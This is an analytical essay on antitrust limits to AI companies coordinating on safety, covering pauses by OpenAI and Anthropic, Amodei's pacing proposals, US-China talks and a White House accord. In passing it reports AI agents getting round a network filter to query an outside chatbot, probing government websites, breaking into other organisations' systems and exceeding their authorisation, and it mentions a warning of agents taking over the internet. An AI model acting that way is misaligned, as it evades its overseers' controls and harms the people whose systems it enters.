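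Sharing safety information is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. Suppose Google finds a trick that makes any chatbot explain how to break into a network, and warns OpenAI and Anthropic. The warning helps them repair their products without revealing Google's prices or plans, so a court would very probably allow it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar view of companies that warn one another about cyber threats. The legal risk rises if the engineers also discuss when they will release the repaired models, because a company that knows its rival won't launch before March has less reason to hurry.

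Companies can also adopt a common standard, such as a shared test of whether a model's safeguards hold. Standards help customers compare products, but a group of companies can use one to keep a competitor out of the market. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electric cables, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted against approving plastic conduit. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies' actions from antitrust law. Developers of closed models might face a similar claim if they wrote a standard that required an off-switch, which open-weight models can't have.

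An agreement to slow development or release carries the most legal risk. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back anti-smog equipment. The companies had presented their arrangement as joint research on pollution. They settled that year without admitting the charge. AI developers who agreed to slow down would also be promising not to offer a better product before their rivals did, though their purpose would be to increase safety, the opposite of the carmakers' alleged purpose.

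A safety purpose probably wouldn't protect agreements to slow down from antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so judges couldn't accept the defence that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers who defended a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

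The wording and structure of an agreement also matter. Holland & Knight think a court would look quite differently at companies that funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. They also discuss "checkpoints", under which, once a model could break into software on its own at a certain rate, it would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer went further. Such an agreement falls somewhere between a standard and a slowdown. It is easier to defend than a fixed delay for everybody because a developer whose model passed the checks quickly could carry on.

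### What the government could permit

An agreement that breaks antitrust law is still illegal if officials encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, decided in 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up gasoline prices and had tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court ruled that companies could get immunity only in the way Congress had laid down. Developers who agreed at the White House to slow down would likewise not get immunity from the government's encouragement alone.

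There are several lawful routes, though, with different amounts of protection.

| Route | What it would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The companies jointly lobby for a law | Joint lobbying is generally protected, and the law would bind unwilling companies too | Congress has to pass it |
| The Justice Department writes that it has no present intention to sue | A federal case becomes unlikely | Customers can still sue for three times their losses |
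| The companies register joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason, and damages fall to the actual loss | A bare agreement to slow down doesn't qualify |
| The President sponsors a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies get a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement | Officials must find a threat to national defence and show that a less restrictive agreement wouldn't work |
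| Congress passes a special exemption | As much as Congress chooses | Companies could misuse it if nobody supervises them |

The research act also covers bodies that write standards, provided their procedures are open and balanced. A private meeting of the largest developers would probably not qualify. The act also protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it.

Supervision matters most where an exemption is broad, because the companies would no longer face the lawsuits that normally deter collusion. An official attending the talks could stop a conversation that drifted from training limits to prices. The official would also need some technical knowledge to recognize that a promise to wait six weeks before letting a new model help build its successor is plausibly about safety, unlike a promise to delay price cuts by the same period.

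### What the companies did alone

Section 1 doesn't apply when a company decides on its own to slow down, because there is no agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such decisions in 2026. The first four rows below are based on the companies' own posts and on reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India. The last row is based on InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

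| Announced or reported | Company | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training of its latest models; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments paused for several weeks; outside cyber tests halted | Better alignment and security |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools paused | An agent in training had got round a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
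| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, shelved | In internal tests it didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model moved from November to January | Stronger protection of the model's parameters, and better alignment |

The training paused in August was reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. A training environment is the simulated setting for those tasks, such as a computer network to explore. Alignment means getting a model to do what its developer intends. News reports differed on the cause of OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that contacted the chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

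Rivals kept working while OpenAI held back. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. In the weeks when customers might otherwise have had GPT-6.1 Astra, Google made Gemini 4 Argon available to everyone and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. OpenAI's revenue also stalled that autumn.

But Google and Anthropic had been preparing these models for a long time and would probably have released them anyway. OpenAI also sold the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 in November, so its slow sales may have had more to do with its products than with the pause. To show that a rival exploited a pause, an investigator would need to find that the rival brought a launch forward or dropped a test after hearing about it. No public evidence seems to show this.

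There is some evidence that one developer's pause can encourage another to pause. Anthropic announced its pause two weeks after OpenAI announced one, and may have been following OpenAI's example. But both companies had just learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that alone could explain both decisions.

Anthropic's latest delay is a harder test, because it affects the model the company will sell later in 2027. The company put the delay at six weeks or more and said no security incident had caused it. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue it has given up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi warns that circumstances sometimes dictate Anthropic's choices in ways that aren't obvious, so a delay that looks like a sacrifice may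 have had other causes.

### Two calls for a common pace

A company that pauses alone can lose ground, so some people in the industry want everyone to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of AI companies proposed a common pace in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many frustrated safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

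Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents could do. He warned that within six to 12 months a group of more capable agents might be able to take over the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would allow safety research to reduce the danger greatly.

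His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, access badges and company laptops, to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Holland & Knight report that he compared these evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They could limit computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for these agreements, from a ban on bioweapons made with AI's help to a complete pause.

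Amodei recognised that joint limits pose an antitrust problem, writing that some forms of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Letting in outside evaluators avoids this problem because each company can do it alone. Anthropic promised to do so whatever its rivals did.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, agreeing on the need "to pace the frontier" and saying that his company would also admit evaluators (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would be a much weaker measure, because Amodei worries about developers using their best models to build better ones,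 which they can do without releasing anything.

Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive, implying on 15 September that the industry didn't need a common slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had voluntarily delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement, but Meta was some way behind the leaders, so it had less to lose by waiting than OpenAI or Anthropic would have.

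President Trump rejected the proposal. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His main reason, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". But companies often ask for rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves, and several critics suspect Amodei of doing this.

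The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. A common slowdown would also benefit the leaders even if there were no newcomers. If every developer worked at half speed, the typical stay at the top of Epoch's index would grow from about seven weeks to about fourteen, giving whoever led at the start twice as long to sell the best model.

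Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so the two disagree less than the article's title suggests.

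On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation by Congress, two of which concern the pace of AI development. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. The government could also block training when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A legal duty of this kind would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another.

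The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is long by the industry's standards. Anthropic's last two Fable models each came ten to 12 weeks after the one before, so the wait would take up most or all of the time between models, and the newest model could do little to help build its immediate successor. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, about a fifth of ten weeks. The difference gives some idea of how far the company thinks it can go while its rivals don't have to wait.

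The evaluators are the only part of the September plan that both leading companies promised to adopt, and the promise has proved hard to keep in full. thezvi welcomes what the companies have done but says the evaluators have less access than an employee, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. If evaluators can't see how a developer trains its models, they can't confirm to its rivals that it has slowed down.

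### Slowing down while ahead

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He would accept slowing down as long as the United States stays ahead, so how long the country can slow down depends on the size of its lead.

If Chinese developers keep their usual speed, each month that American developers delay a given level of capability shortens the American lead by a month. The best estimates for 2026 put that lead at roughly four to eight months, so the lead alone is too short to provide Amodei's extra year or two.

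He therefore wants to slow China as well. He has asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign computing power and take stronger measures against distillation. To see how much this matters, suppose the lead is six months, both countries normally advance equally fast, and American developers work at half speed for a year. They would make six months' worth of normal progress.

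| Speed of Chinese developers | Their progress in the year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months' worth | None |
| Three-quarters | 9 months' worth | 3 months |
| Half | 6 months' worth | 6 months |

A year at half speed delays American capabilities by only six months. To delay them by a full year, American developers would have to work at half speed for two years, and the United States would keep its lead only if China slowed equally over the same period. Losing all overseas computing power might slow Moonshot to half speed, but that is a worst case for one company, and Chinese chipmakers will probably make up some of the loss by 2028.

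Two things might make the calculation more favourable to Amodei. If American developers release less, their Chinese rivals have less to distil. Chinese developers may also be better at following than at leading, so if they caught up with American developers who had slowed down, they might slow down too. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

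The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It draws on a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In this model, two rivals may both pause, both race, or both prefer to pause while fearing that the other will cheat. In a fourth case, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the trailing rival sprints to catch up. In the newspaper's view, Amodei's essay describes this case. According to the model, the sprint ends when the rival comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but a smaller supply of chips doesn't end it.

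This is a good objection to relying on export controls forever, but they can still help Amodei gain the time he needs, because a rival with fewer chips progresses more slowly even if it never decides to stop. The controls may also do harm that the calculation above leaves out, if they convince Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a cover for containment.

Trump and his officials reject the bargain in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", and someone who believes this won't give up even one month of lead for safety. The view makes sense if AI development ends in a single decisive victory, but so far the leading American companies have repeatedly lost the lead and caught up again.

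The case for slowing down while ahead therefore supports a delay of a few months, especially if the chip rules work about as well as officials hope, but not an American slowdown of a year or two that China doesn't match. Supporters also have a reason to act soon, because the United States could lose its lead and, with it, the chance to slow down while ahead.

### What the talks with China could add

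After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced on the 25th a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios and Reuters reported. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei has praised both the channel and the plan for further cooperation.

Neither government agreed to slow down, so the talks don't show that China would match an American delay. But they do count against the claim that Beijing won't discuss AI safety with Washington at all. The two governments share at least one interest. If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, both would want to establish quickly that it was an accident. Reports of such accidents might also convince Chinese officials that the danger is real, which would end the sprint in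 the Leuven model.

But China's reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile. According to Alberto, an independent commentator, Xi said it came from a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance through technological barriers. In November, less than two months after the dialogue was announced, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers. Each measure like this gives the United States more room to slow down alone but makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

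Even willing governments would have trouble checking on each other. The New Indian Express illustrates this with nuclear treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which the other side couldn't detect reliably. Later agreements capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside could tell the difference, but the American companies have found it hard to give full access even to evaluators they chose. An agreement on something visible, such as prompt reports of serious incidents, seems much more realistic for now than a shared limit on the pace of development.

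### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed a milder agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

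Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they did not hack into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an external auditor or evaluator would check it independently. A committee of independent board members would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

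The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore both report passing an audit after very different tests.

The accord has no legal force, though the signatories accept that its measures could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for standards across the industry. The accord does not limit the speed of development, which may explain why it was signed both by someone who doubted the need for a slowdown and by someone who had just demanded one.

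On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies to set deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor, reports four goals with deadlines. The table is based on the White House's statement, as quoted by CNA.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
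| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The companies got four weeks to hire an auditor. Anthropic had a head start because it already works with outside evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. An auditor with such a contract has some reason not to upset its client, a problem also familiar in financial auditing. The accord's board committees could reduce this problem if they, rather than managers, chose the auditor and set its fee.

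The deadlines are easy to check but don't require much. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December and give it little to examine, or adopt minimum standards that it already meets. The White House hasn't announced any penalty for missing a date. Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk, and the accord gives the other five no way to make that company keep its commitments.

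Still, credible audit reports could reassure developers willing to take precautions as long as their rivals do. For this to work, the auditors would have to use comparable tests and share at least a summary of the results with the other companies.

Officials may also press harder than the text suggests. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force had told developers to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force's report is due in February 2027, shortly after the second set of deadlines, so it could say which companies had kept their promises. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer might not want to be the only one that had broken them.

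The accord's promises raise few antitrust concerns, because each company can improve its own controls without restricting what it sells. The regular meetings on standards need more care, because smaller developers and most makers of open-weight models are not represented there. If the six companies adopted a standard that excluded them, these developers could complain, as the plastics manufacturer did.

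### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, and it can also act against companies that deceive their customers. On 30 September, the day after the accord was signed, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety and had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so it can't have been a response to Amodei's proposal. Nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC suspects the companies of an unlawful agreement.

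The FTC hasn't published a list of its questions, but its power over deceptive practices would allow it to compare what a developer tells customers about safety with what the developer does. The agency has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises, and the same power could give the accord a little of the legal force it lacks. If a company advertised that an independent auditor checked its models, and the auditor had never seen them, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The threat would be weaker against a company that had promised only to "aim" at something.

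The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, together with the Director of National Intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, in *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force negotiates deadlines with companies that his agency is investigating. Those companies also need to know which joint standards he would consider lawful, so they may find it hard to refuse his requests. He could make cooperation legally safer by publishing guidance on what developers may discuss and agree on, but even his written approval wouldn't stop a competitor or customer from suing.
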